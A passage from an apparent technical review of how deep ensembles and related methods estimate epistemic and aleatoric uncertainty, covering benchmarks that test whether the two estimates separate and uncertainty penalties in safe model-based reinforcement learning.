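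Weights can be undetermined in ways that affect no prediction, as with the interchangeable units described earlier. Rügamer finds further cases in one-hidden-layer networks with more units than the true function requires. Two units can then split one unit's contribution in any proportion, such as 30% and 70% or half each, without changing the output. In experiments with up to 16,384 examples, the variance of the predictions shrank towards zero as the dataset grew, but the variance of the weights did not.

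Rügamer also identifies a case where the limiting distribution of a deep ensemble has the same form as the exact posterior. This requires unlimited data and a network with exactly the right number of units. The members then differ only in how their units are arranged, and they all make the same predictions because nothing about the function remains unknown. Zero spread is therefore correct in this case, although it is misleading in the two-region example.

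### Anchoring members to a prior

The best defence of ensembles is that a small change in training can turn their members into true samples from a posterior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for linear models with bell-shaped noise of known variance *σ*² and a bell-shaped prior of variance *λ* on each weight. To make one member, the designer

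1. adds fresh random noise of variance *σ*² to every training label
2. draws a set of weights *θ̃* from the prior
3. finds the weights *θ* that minimize the sum below, in which *ỹ*ᵢ is a noisy label and *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's prediction.

Σ(*ỹ*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))² + (*σ*²/*λ*) × ‖*θ* − *θ̃*‖²

The second term anchors the member to its own draw from the prior. Each repetition of the procedure gives an independent sample from the exact posterior.

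The simplest case shows why both sources of randomness are necessary. Suppose a learner measures an unknown length three times, and the prior and the noise in each measurement both have a variance of 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior variance of 1/4.

| What differs between members | Each member's estimate | Variance across members |
|---|---|---|
| Only the starting weights | Mean of the three measurements | 0 |
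| Noise added to the measurements | Mean of three noisy measurements | 0.33 |
| The anchor | Mean of the three measurements and a prior draw | 0.06 |
| Both the noise and the anchor | Mean of three noisy measurements and a prior draw | **0.25** |

The first row is an ordinary deep ensemble. This problem has only one best answer given the data, so the members all converge on it and their spread is zero. That spread indicates no ignorance, even though three more measurements would improve the estimate considerably.

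For neural networks, Osband and his co-authors recommend a version that uses *prior functions*. Each member is the sum of two networks, one trained and one with fixed random weights. Training fits the sum to the data, so the members tend to agree there. Away from the data, the fixed networks still differ, and training does not push the other networks to cancel those differences. In their experiments, this worked better than ensembles without a prior and better than anchoring the weights directly.

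They acknowledge that the samples are no longer exact when the network isn't linear. Ordinary practice breaks other conditions. Designers choose the starting scale to make training stable, not to express a belief. All members see the same labels, with no added noise. Many designers use *weight decay*, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. In the example with one training point, weight decay would eventually shrink the second weight to zero in every member, and the spread would vanish even though the data contain no information about that weight. The proof therefore supports prior functions much better than it supports the ensembles people usually train, for which it is a weak argument.

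Even with prior functions, someone has to choose a prior whose size matches what the learner knows. Some methods that produce varied predictions also fail the basic test of learning from data. Osband and colleagues show that *dropout*, the method of randomly switching off connections that Kendall and Gal used, gives the same distribution of predictions if you repeat every training example a thousand times, so its spread is the same after ten observations as after ten thousand that show the same pattern.

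### Resampling the data

Another defence of ensembles does not require a prior. It uses the *bootstrap*, a standard method for estimating how much a result would vary between samples by repeatedly resampling a single data set. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) train a model on each of many randomly reweighted versions of the data and apply the entropy split to the predictions. They prove that the ratio of the resulting epistemic estimate to the true mutual information approaches 1 as the data set grows.

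A coin example shows both the strength of this result and its main limitation. If a coin lands heads 70 times in 100, the fraction of heads in resampled data has a standard deviation of 0.046, close to the 0.045 for a Bayesian learner's posterior over the coin's bias, starting from a uniform prior. But after ten heads in ten tosses, resampling gives a spread of zero, the same fault the reference distribution had, while the posterior's standard deviation is still 0.08.

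Jain and Bates divide their estimate into a part due to random seeds and a part due to resampling, then compare both with a deep ensemble. They use two datasets of photographs, one of skin images and one of news articles. All amounts in the table are relative to the part due to seeds.

| Data set | Training examples | Part due to resampling | Deep ensemble's estimate | Rank correlation between the ensemble's estimate and the seed part |
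|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The figures for resampling are probably a little too high, because Jain and Bates averaged over ten seeds for each resampled data set (four for ImageNet), which leaves some variation from the seeds.

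Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles succeed because they capture the larger part of an asymptotically correct estimate, the part that comes from random seeds. The experiments show that seeds matter more than resampling, but the theorem doesn't explain why the seed part should measure ignorance. It assumes that the model is correctly specified, that the data can identify its parameters and that training finds the best fit. Under those assumptions every seed leads to the same predictions, so the seed part is zero and resampling accounts for the whole estimate. A large seed part is evidence that real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Jain and Bates call correct specification and identifiability "tenuous" for deep networks.

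Their practical advice raises the same problem. They suggest that someone who wants to reduce uncertainty may do better to train a larger ensemble than to collect more data. Averaging over more seeds removes procedural variation and often improves the predictions, but it adds no information about the world. It seems strange to call uncertainty ignorance in the usual sense if a designer can reduce it by buying computing time, even if more data would also reduce it.

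### Errors that all members share

No amount of resampling or reseeding can reveal an error that every member makes. For squared error, the relationship is exact:

average error of the members = spread + error of their average prediction

Suppose the true value is 10. If three members predict 5, 10 and 15, their average squared error is 16.7. All of it is spread, because their average prediction is correct. If they predict 13, 14 and 15 instead, their average squared error is again 16.7, but the spread is only 0.7. The other 16 comes from error the members share, since their average prediction is 4 too high. An observer who sees only the predictions would trust the second ensemble far more.

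The shared error also affects the aleatoric estimate. A network that predicts both a mean and a variance learns the variance from the size of its own errors, so mistakes in the mean raise the predicted variance just as noise does. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, with a lot of noise. A deep ensemble failed to follow the oscillations and reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty on the left, even though nearly all of its error there came from ignorance of the curve.

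A straight line fitted to a parabola goes wrong in the same way because no straight line can match a parabola, but the networks in this experiment could have represented the curve. Jiménez and his co-authors attribute the error to regularization, which favors simpler functions and which designers build into training so that networks can learn from limited data. Every member of the ensemble is regularized in the same way, so every member smooths the curve in the same places.

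*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that a second-order model can still be trustworthy for particular inputs if its reported beliefs are suitably calibrated. But it proves that such a model can't encode the shared error in its spread. Both sides therefore accept that spread leaves out the shared error, but they disagree about how much this matters.

Jiménez and his co-authors recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. The identity above supports this for one quantity, the average error of the members, which can't be smaller than their spread. It gives no lower bound on the error of the ensemble's prediction, which was zero in the first example despite a spread of 16.7. It also gives no lower bound on a Bayesian learner's ignorance. In Young's linear example, a large enough starting scale can make the spread exceed the posterior variance by any factor.

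### Spread in larger models

Ensemble members often agree more as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, compares this to grouping an ensemble's members and looking only at each group's average prediction. Suppose the members are samples from the belief about coin C, so half are certain of heads and half of tails. The total disagreement is one bit however they are grouped, but most of it is now within the groups, where the averages don't show it.

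| Members in each group | Disagreement between groups (bits) | Disagreement within groups (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR10 into larger and larger groups. As the groups grew, disagreement between them about photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen, shrank towards zero. It also became a slightly less reliable sign that these photographs were unfamiliar.

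Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network is already an ensemble, because its layers average over many internal units. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, making the networks wider reduced their disagreement about digits and about pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then took a single wide network and selected ten subsets of its connections that could each do the task but differed as much as possible. These subsets disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks.

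This is suggestive, but a search for varied subnetworks would probably find some variety whether or not the network normally works by averaging them. Kirsch accepts that the result doesn't prove the hypothesis.

Kirsch also cites a theory of infinitely wide networks, in which every starting point supposedly leads to the same final function. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) reach a different conclusion in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*. In their analysis of very wide networks, the trained network equals its random starting function plus a correction that fits the data, so the starting weights still affect the predictions. This resembles Young's second theorem, in which the spread away from the data is whatever remains of the starting weights. Width alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained networks agree, and the scale of the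 starting function also matters.

A network's design can also make ensemble members agree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines ensembles of networks that make predictions about connected items, such as sensors along a road, by repeatedly averaging each item with its neighbours. The members gave very similar predictions despite independent starting weights. When the test data differed from the training data and errors grew, using an ensemble still improved the logarithmic loss by less than 3%. The agreement seems to come largely from the averaging that all the members perform.

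Less disagreement isn't necessarily a fault, because larger models may have less left to learn, so it is more useful to compare the spread with the error. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) do this for language models in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They divide the avoidable part of a model's loss into a visible part, which combining the ensemble's members removes, and an invisible part, which remains in the combined prediction.

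As models grew, both the spread and the error they shared shrank, but the shared error, which the spread does not reveal, shrank faster. In one family of models that differed only in their random seeds, a tenfold increase in size reduced the spread by about 31% and the shared error by about 42%. Spread therefore made up a growing share of the avoidable loss. If it had begun as 20% of that loss, it would have risen to 23%.

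This result is more favorable to ensembles than Kirsch's results, but it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text would be to a perfect model, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated the calculation over a range of estimates and found a similar trend when they compared the models with a reference model instead. Even by their account, the ensemble's spread doesn't show a large part of the error.

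They also found that members disagree less if they share more of their training. Training a large language model several times from scratch is expensive, so designers often train one model most of the way, then finish training several copies separately. The later the copies separate, the smaller their spread. Ensembles of small add-ons attached to one finished model have the same limitation, because all members share any error from the common stage of training.

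### Reading a given spread

A designer can test what an ensemble's spread measures by changing something that carries no information about the world, such as the scale of the starting weights. If halving that scale cuts the spread at some input to a quarter, as Young's formula predicts, the size of the spread reflects the training procedure. The spread may still be a good guide to which inputs are unfamiliar, but the designer shouldn't treat it as an amount of ignorance or add it to a cost in dollars.

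Spread can support the stronger reading when the members approximate samples from a justified posterior. For a linear model, Osband's procedure guarantees this if the prior and the noise level are right. For a well-specified model with plenty of data, resampling gives nearly the same answer without a choice of prior. Prior functions extend the idea to neural networks, but only approximately, and the designer has to check the approximation. Even a perfect posterior sample doesn't show which data would reduce the ignorance, so the two-region problem remains.

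Ensemble spread sometimes measures neither ignorance nor the full effect of the training procedure. If the copies share most of their training and separate only late, their spread shows only the effect of the last stage. Networks can also have very different weights and still make identical predictions, as Rügamer's do, and collecting more data would not remove those differences.

A small spread is harder to interpret than a large one, because knowledge, weight decay, averaging and a shared mistake can all produce it. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for shared error separately, using held-out data or expert judgement. Held-out data would reveal the shared error of the three members that predicted 13, 14 and 15 when the answer was 10, but they can't reveal shared errors on kinds of input they don't contain.

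## Tests of whether the two estimates separate in practice

Researchers have also tested directly whether the estimate called aleatoric responds to noise and the estimate called epistemic responds to ignorance. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that this test alone is too easy. Total uncertainty rises with both noise and ignorance, so a program that reported the total under both names would pass. They therefore also require each estimate to stay the same when only the other kind of uncertainty changes, which they call *orthogonality*.

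### What a fair test needs

To test orthogonality, a researcher has to vary noise and ignorance independently. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes a common design called Dirty-MNIST. A network trains on ordinary handwritten digits and on ambiguous ones that could belong to either of two classes. The researcher then tests it on both kinds of digit and on pictures of clothing, which it has never seen. The two estimates should respond like this:

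| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | Both low (ordinary digits) | Only epistemic high (clothing) |
| **Ambiguous** | Only aleatoric high (ambiguous digits) | Both high (no images) |

Dirty-MNIST has no inputs that combine noise and ignorance, so it can't show how the two estimates behave when both are present. The clothing images are also an awkward choice because a shirt isn't any of the ten digits, so there is no correct amount of noise for the network to estimate.

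In real data, the photographs that people find ambiguous may also be the kinds that are rarest in a network's training data. Correct estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would then be correlated. A correlation between the two estimates is therefore evidence that they fail to separate the two uncertainties only if it is higher than the correlation between the true quantities.

### High correlations on photographs

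Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the largest early test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, with nineteen methods on CIFAR10 and eighteen of them on ImageNet. They applied the entropy split to the twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution and measured the rank correlation between its two terms across test images, which is 1 if both terms put the images in the same order. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR10.

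These correlations can occur even if a network's estimates don't conflate noise with ignorance. Suppose an ensemble has two members whose log-odds differ by 1 on every image. If they assign probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62 to "cat" for a hard image, the aleatoric term is 0.96 bits and the epistemic term is 0.044 bits. If they assign 0.971 and 0.989 for an easier image, the terms are 0.14 and 0.003 bits. Both terms are higher for the harder image even though the members disagree equally in log-odds. An ensemble with roughly constant disagreement in log-odds would produce a very high rank correlation between the two terms on any set of images that ranged from easy to hard.

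Mucsányi and colleagues also gave the methods two tasks that should each depend on only one kind of uncertainty. Telling corrupted photographs from normal ones should depend on ignorance, and predicting how much human labellers disagreed about each photograph should depend on noise. Almost all the methods' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with human disagreement.

The exception was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. It was the best at detecting corrupted photographs and had no correlation with human disagreement. When Mucsányi and colleagues paired it with the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.15. They take this as evidence that the high correlations are a fault of the decomposition formulas and not of ImageNet.

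This is weaker evidence than it looks. The Mahalanobis method was the only one trained to detect these corruptions at this severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. It also failed to predict which normal photographs the network would get wrong. A corruption detector can easily be unrelated to noise without measuring ignorance about ordinary images. Corruptions such as blur remove information from a photograph, so they should raise aleatoric uncertainty too.

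Mucsányi and colleagues accept that some correlation is inevitable because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones. By comparing human disagreement with the models' epistemic estimates, they estimate that this inevitable correlation is at most 0.45. But errors in the models' estimates could lower the result, so the inevitable correlation could be higher than 0.45.

A method's performance on one task was also a poor guide to its performance on another. Even for a single task, results often didn't carry over from one data set to the other. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the rankings of the methods on CIFAR10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

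### Changing the data and the labels

In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) had already found that the two estimates interact in experiments on a toy curve and photographs of facial expressions. Of the four methods they compared, ensembles separated the estimates best.

De Jong and colleagues ran two controlled experiments to test whether the two estimates separate. In one, they trained networks on 1% to 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic uncertainty. In the other, they randomly swapped 0% to 100% of the labels, which should change mainly the aleatoric uncertainty. Nobody can observe the true uncertainties, so they used the loss of accuracy in each experiment as a substitute.

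Their error score averages four differences between the correlations they wanted and the ones they found. It is 0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for a program that reports a perfect total under both names. The entropy split did better than a rival method on every data set they used for the comparison. These are its results for ensembles, ignoring the signs of the unwanted correlations:

| Ensemble | Aleatoric estimate with noise | Epistemic estimate with ignorance | Aleatoric estimate with ignorance | Epistemic estimate with noise | Error score |
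|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR10, trained from scratch | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR10, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.73 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate changed with the amount of data but barely with the label noise, while the aleatoric estimate changed with both. De Jong and colleagues conclude that only the aleatoric estimate fails on this dataset. This result is compatible with the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found, because de Jong and colleagues compare averages over a whole test set in each experiment. The average epistemic estimate can stay the same as label noise increases, even if the epistemic and aleatoric estimates are highest for the same photographs.

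Pretraining clearly made separation worse in this experiment, and Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks for ImageNet. But pretraining can't fully explain their results. According to de Jong and colleagues, the CIFAR10 networks in their benchmark were trained from scratch, and the correlations for those networks were mostly even higher.

The error score also has two weaknesses. First, a correlation does not measure the size of a change, so an aleatoric estimate that rose only from 0.500 to 0.502 as the data set changed could count as a complete failure. Second, label noise should raise epistemic uncertainty somewhat, so a correct epistemic estimate would fail the test slightly when data are scarce. Suppose a learner has to find out which of two classes a new symbol belongs to. One reliable label is enough, but if 40% of labels are wrong, the learner is only 77% sure after seeing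 three labels that agree.

The aleatoric estimate can err in either direction. As the training set grew, the estimate rose in de Jong and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiment but fell in Wimmer and colleagues' experiment, which used the same photographs and formula. A likely reason is the length of training. De Jong and colleagues made more passes through the data when the training set was smaller, which can make networks overconfident, whereas networks trained too briefly on a few images still make uncertain predictions.

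### Tests where the truth is known

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* tests methods against the true uncertainties instead of substitutes for them. It takes inputs from 13 real data sets and generates the outcomes from a known random process, so researchers can calculate what an ideal learner would believe after seeing the training data. This gives correct aleatoric and epistemic values for every input. The benchmark has 312 tasks, all of which involve predicting a number, and compares 17 methods.

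If epistemic uncertainty means the variance of the ideal learner's belief, the correct values of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty have an average rank correlation of 0.42. Anyone who expected zero would therefore wrongly conclude that a perfect method fails to separate them. The two estimates from an ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the correct value. The correlation was 0.50 for a method that used dropout and 1.00 for one based on decision trees, whose two estimates therefore gave identical rankings.

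The correlation between the ensemble's two estimates is 0.07 too low if epistemic uncertainty excludes the error of the method's own prediction, and 0.10 too high if it includes that error. The estimates can be inaccurate even when their correlation is close to the true one. Across methods, the rank correlation between the estimated and correct values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty defined to include prediction error.

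The same work tests whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good substitute for measuring ignorance. The methods were trained on white wines and then had to pick out red ones. Red wines differ so much from white that a simple measure of distance from the training data ranked a red wine above a white one 98% of the time. Methods that did well on this task had also done well in the main benchmark. In a second test, the red and white wines were equally far from the training data. Ensembles did best, at 67%, while one of the two best methods in the main benchmark fell from 98% to 53%, hardly better than guessing.

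*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* explains why this can happen. The best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is how common an input is among unfamiliar cases divided by how common it is among familiar ones, which doesn't depend on the labels. An input can be new even though the learner already knows its outcome probabilities, as with a new coin that the learner knows to be fair. A correct epistemic estimate would not flag such an input.

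A better target is regret, the extra loss from not knowing the true probabilities. When many people have labelled the same photograph, researchers can estimate those probabilities from the share who chose each label. When the paper ranked fourteen methods in this way, the ranking was largely unlike those for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for active learning. Each ranking was stable across random seeds, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

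### Questions with several right answers

Most tests of uncertainty estimation methods for language models use questions with one correct answer, which have no aleatoric uncertainty. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested the same methods on ambiguous questions, such as naming one princess in the film *Frozen*. They estimated the "true" probability of each answer by counting how often Wikipedia mentions the fact, which gives 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from these probabilities to the model's.

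The table shows how often each estimate identified which of two questions had the higher epistemic uncertainty, where guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover six language models. TriviaQA has one correct answer per question, and the other two data sets include ambiguous questions.

| Estimate | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's answers, grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
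| Mutual information in an ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Tomov and colleagues argue that the results on TriviaQA are good because, when only one answer is correct, a model that spreads its probability widely must assign too little probability to that answer, so high entropy guarantees a large error. When several answers are correct, an even split may be exactly right or badly wrong. No formula that uses only the model's prediction can distinguish these cases, for the same reason that a prediction of 1/2 doesn't show whether a learner is facing coin A or coin C.

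Their argument against ensembles is less conclusive. Suppose that three models each give a different answer probability 1, and that all three answers are equally common. The mutual information is then at its maximum, even though the average prediction is exactly right. But the true distribution is not among the three predictions. If it were equally likely to be any one of them, the mutual information would exactly equal the expected error of their average. The example shows that an ensemble can represent the wrong beliefs, and the three models in the experiment (versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen) were never designed to represent a posterior.

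The definition of the truth is also open to question. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time is always right, yet this definition gives it an epistemic uncertainty of 0.89 nats, the same as for a model that gives the only correct answer to a trivia question 41% of the time. Tomov and colleagues checked that other ways of counting gave similar probabilities, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown language models would approach the Wikipedia frequencies with unlimited data. So the poor scores partly measure how badly the methods predict a mismatch with Wikipedia, rather than ignorance of the facts.

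### Three explanations of the entanglement

The two estimates may be entangled because the methods approximate the learner's belief poorly, because noise and ignorance occur together in the test data, or because uncertainty itself doesn't divide into two kinds. The results support all three explanations to some extent, but poor approximation best explains the highest correlations.

If the entanglement comes from approximation, it should change with the method even when the data stay the same. This happened with pretraining and in the benchmark with known answers, where correlations ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 on identical tasks. Fixing a known defect should also help. Some networks represent very different inputs in nearly the same way, which makes new inputs hard to recognize. *Spectral normalization* limits this by restricting the network's weights. It raised the rank correlation with the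 correct epistemic value by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's representation, but it made no difference to ensembles.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) builds the two estimates separately. Its epistemic estimate is the variance of an ensemble, which rises when the model is wrong. Its aleatoric estimate is nearly the same for right and wrong predictions, and it tracks human disagreement only on data sets that have labels for it. This suggests that the estimates can separate when each has its own source of information. However, an estimate trained to predict human disagreement measures noise only if noise is the reason people disagree.

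If the data cause the entanglement between the two estimates, even correct estimates should be correlated, and the entanglement should disappear when researchers vary noise and ignorance independently. The correlation of 0.42 between the correct values confirms the first prediction and shows that some earlier criticism was too harsh. That figure comes from tabular data rather than photographs, so it can't be subtracted from the ImageNet results, but it is far below 0.99. The second prediction failed in de Jong and colleagues' experiments, where the aleatoric estimate still changed with the amount of data.

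In the benchmark with known answers, both the epistemic and aleatoric values can be calculated for every input. For those tasks, this rules out one reading of the claim that uncertainty can't be split, which is that no correct pair of values exists. A weaker claim is that several pairs are correct, depending on the definition and the task. The ensemble result fits this weaker claim, because the correlation between the ensemble's two estimates was too low by one definition and too high by another.

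Better approximations would not remove all of the entanglement, because even an exact Bayesian learner's aleatoric term changes as data arrive, as it did for coin B. Under De Jong and colleagues' test, this change would count as a failure of orthogonality, although the learner has made no mistake. Running their data-size experiment on a problem simple enough to solve exactly would show how much change to expect from a correct learner. Only change beyond that amount would be evidence of a bad approximation.

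## What an agent penalizes when it penalizes epistemic uncertainty

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation (or *state*), that earns as much reward as possible. Designers often also limit a second quantity, called a *cost*, such as the number of times a robot exceeds a safe speed. If trial and error in the real world is too dangerous, the agent can learn a model of how the world responds and test policies in it. But a search for the best policy tends to select policies whose results the model predicts too optimistically, so many designers add a penalty for epistemic uncertainty to the predicted cost. They usually justify the penalty with a guarantee that the real cost will stay within the limit, but this guarantee does not depend on the penalty measuring epistemic uncertainty.

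### Deriving the guarantee

Let *c*(*s*, *a*) be the cost of taking action *a* in state *s*. The expected total cost of a policy is

*J* = E[*c*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *γc*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *γ*²*c*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …]

where *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. The agent must keep *J* at or below a limit *C*. It can't calculate *J* without knowing how the world works, so it calculates *Ĵ*, the same sum with the learned model in place of the world. The penalized version replaces each *c* with *c* + *λu*, where *u* is an uncertainty estimate and *λ* is its weight.

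Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derived the guarantee for rewards, and Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to costs. Imagine a run in which the model determines the results of the first *j* actions and the real world determines the rest, and let *W*ⱼ be its expected cost. Then *W*₀ is the real cost *J*, and *W*ⱼ approaches *Ĵ* as *j* grows. Each increase in *j* replaces one real result with a simulated one, which changes the cost only by changing the state the agent reaches. If *V*(*s*′) is the real expected cost from state *s*′ onwards, one replacement changes the expected cost, before discounting, by

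*G*(*s*, *a*) = E_model[*V*(*s*′)] − E_world[*V*(*s*′)]

Adding up all the replacements gives

*Ĵ* − *J* = *γ* × E_model[*G*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *γG*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *γ*²*G*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …]

So the real cost equals the predicted cost with *γG* subtracted at every step. If *λu* is at least *γ*|*G*| at every step, the penalized prediction can't be lower than the real cost, and any policy whose penalized prediction is within the limit is safe in the real world.

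Suppose an action leads to a breakdown costing 100 with a real probability of 3%, but the model's estimate is 1%. The model underestimates the expected later cost by 2, so the penalty has to be at least 2 (ignoring the discount). This is true whether the model has seen too few breakdowns, can fit only straight lines or was given data from a faulty sensor. If every member of an ensemble gives the same 1%, a penalty based on their spread is zero and the guarantee fails. If the model correctly gives 3%, no penalty is necessary, since the predicted cost already includes that risk. Even great ignorance needs no penalty if it has no effect on later costs.

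### How large a margin

Nobody can calculate *G* without knowing the real world, so a designer needs an upper bound on it. One bound uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any event. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1 and *γ* is 0.99, the total discounted cost of a run is at most 100. A distance of just 1% at every step then produces discounted penalties totaling 99, so almost no policy would satisfy a useful limit on cost.

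Ma and colleagues prove a version for worlds with a finite number of states and actions, in which the penalty depends on *n*, the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state:

*u* = √((*S* / 8*n*) × ln(4*SA* / *δ*))

Here *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. This *u* measures ignorance, because it shrinks with every trial. It is also a valid margin, because a table with a separate entry for every state and action can represent any such world. The table's errors therefore come only from having too few trials, whereas a neural network's errors can have other causes.

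Even here the formula requires a lot of data. For a grid of 64 squares with four moves in each and 95% confidence, *u* falls below 0.1 only after about 7,900 trials of every move in every square. Ma and colleagues concede that the formula can rule out every policy, and they describe a common substitute, *κ*/√*n*, for which the designer must choose the scale *κ*.

If the penalty covers the model's error, the agent's caution can also reduce its reward by only a limited amount. Yu and colleagues prove that the learned policy earns at least as much as any other policy would, minus twice the penalties that the other policy would incur. For example, if some policy earns 100 and incurs penalties of 10, the learned policy earns at least 80.

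### Twenty steps

The guarantee covers expected cost, but many safety goals concern something else. Suppose an agent has to act 20 times and chooses between two actions. Action A fails with a known probability of 0.1, independently each time. Action B either always fails, with probability 0.1, or never fails. The uncertainty about A is all aleatoric, and the uncertainty about B is all epistemic.

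| Number of failures in 20 steps | Action A | Action B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Variance | 1.8 | 36 | A |
| Chance of at least one | 0.88 | 0.10 | B |
| Chance of at least four | 0.13 | 0.10 | B |
| Chance of at least five | 0.04 | 0.10 | A |
| Chance of more than five | 0.011 | 0.10 | A |

An epistemic penalty always favors A. This is right for someone who can tolerate a few failures but not many, such as a hospital with four spare pumps. It is wrong for someone who can't tolerate any, because A almost always causes at least one. More generally, B's total is always at one of the two extremes, 0 or 20, so A is the better choice if each additional failure does more damage than the last, and B is better if each does less.

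Suppose the agent uses the standard deviation of its belief about the failure rate as its penalty. This is 0 for A and 0.3 for B, so with a penalty weight of *λ* the penalized costs are 2 and 2 + 6*λ*. If the limit is 2.5, any weight above about 0.083 rules out B. But B's expected cost of 2 already includes the chance that it always fails, so an agent that only has to meet the limit on average, by its own beliefs, needs no penalty. The penalty is necessary if the limit has to hold even when B always fails. B's cost is then 20, and to match that the penalty has to add 18, which requires a weight of 3.

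A designer can also choose a risk measure that covers both kinds of uncertainty. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) optimizes the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. Over the worst 10%, A averages 4.6 failures and B averages 20, so the agent prefers A without a separate epistemic penalty. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) contrasts such measures with *robust* planning, which is averse only to epistemic uncertainty. A robust planner that prepares for the worst plausible model would expect 2 failures from A and 20 from B. It would ignore the 1.1% chance that A fails more than five times, because that would be bad luck on a particular run, not a fault in the model.

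### When the agent can react

The comparison changes if the agent sees each result before it acts again. Suppose it abandons the task after its first failure. It then expects 0.88 failures and 7.9 successful steps with A, and 0.10 failures and 18 successful steps with B.

If the agent has to finish all 20 steps, it can start with B and switch to A if B fails:

| | A throughout | B, switching to A after a failure |
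|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 2 | 0.29 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Chance of more than five failures | 0.011 | 0.0035 |

The second plan is better by every measure, including the one that favored A most strongly. Trying B once is no more likely to cause a failure than trying A once, and the result reveals which kind of action B is. A penalty on B's epistemic uncertainty therefore steers the agent away from the better plan. The penalty still makes sense if the agent can't react in time, for example because it has to start 20 machines at once or because failures take months to show up.

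### Four readings of the penalty

People justify uncertainty penalties in several ways, which lead to different expectations about where the penalty should be large:

- **A margin for model error.** The penalty should be large wherever the model underestimates later costs, whatever the reason.
- **Aversion to ambiguity.** Some people prefer known odds to unknown odds even when the average is the same. A penalty that expresses this preference should be larger for B than for A, even for a single step.
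- **A rule to stay near the data.** The penalty should be large for unfamiliar states and actions, even if the model happens to be accurate there.
- **A regularizer.** The penalty should make training work better, and it doesn't have to measure anything about the world.

One penalty can fit several of these descriptions because, for example, a model is often least accurate far from its data. But the differences become clear in what particular algorithms compute.

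### What the algorithms compute

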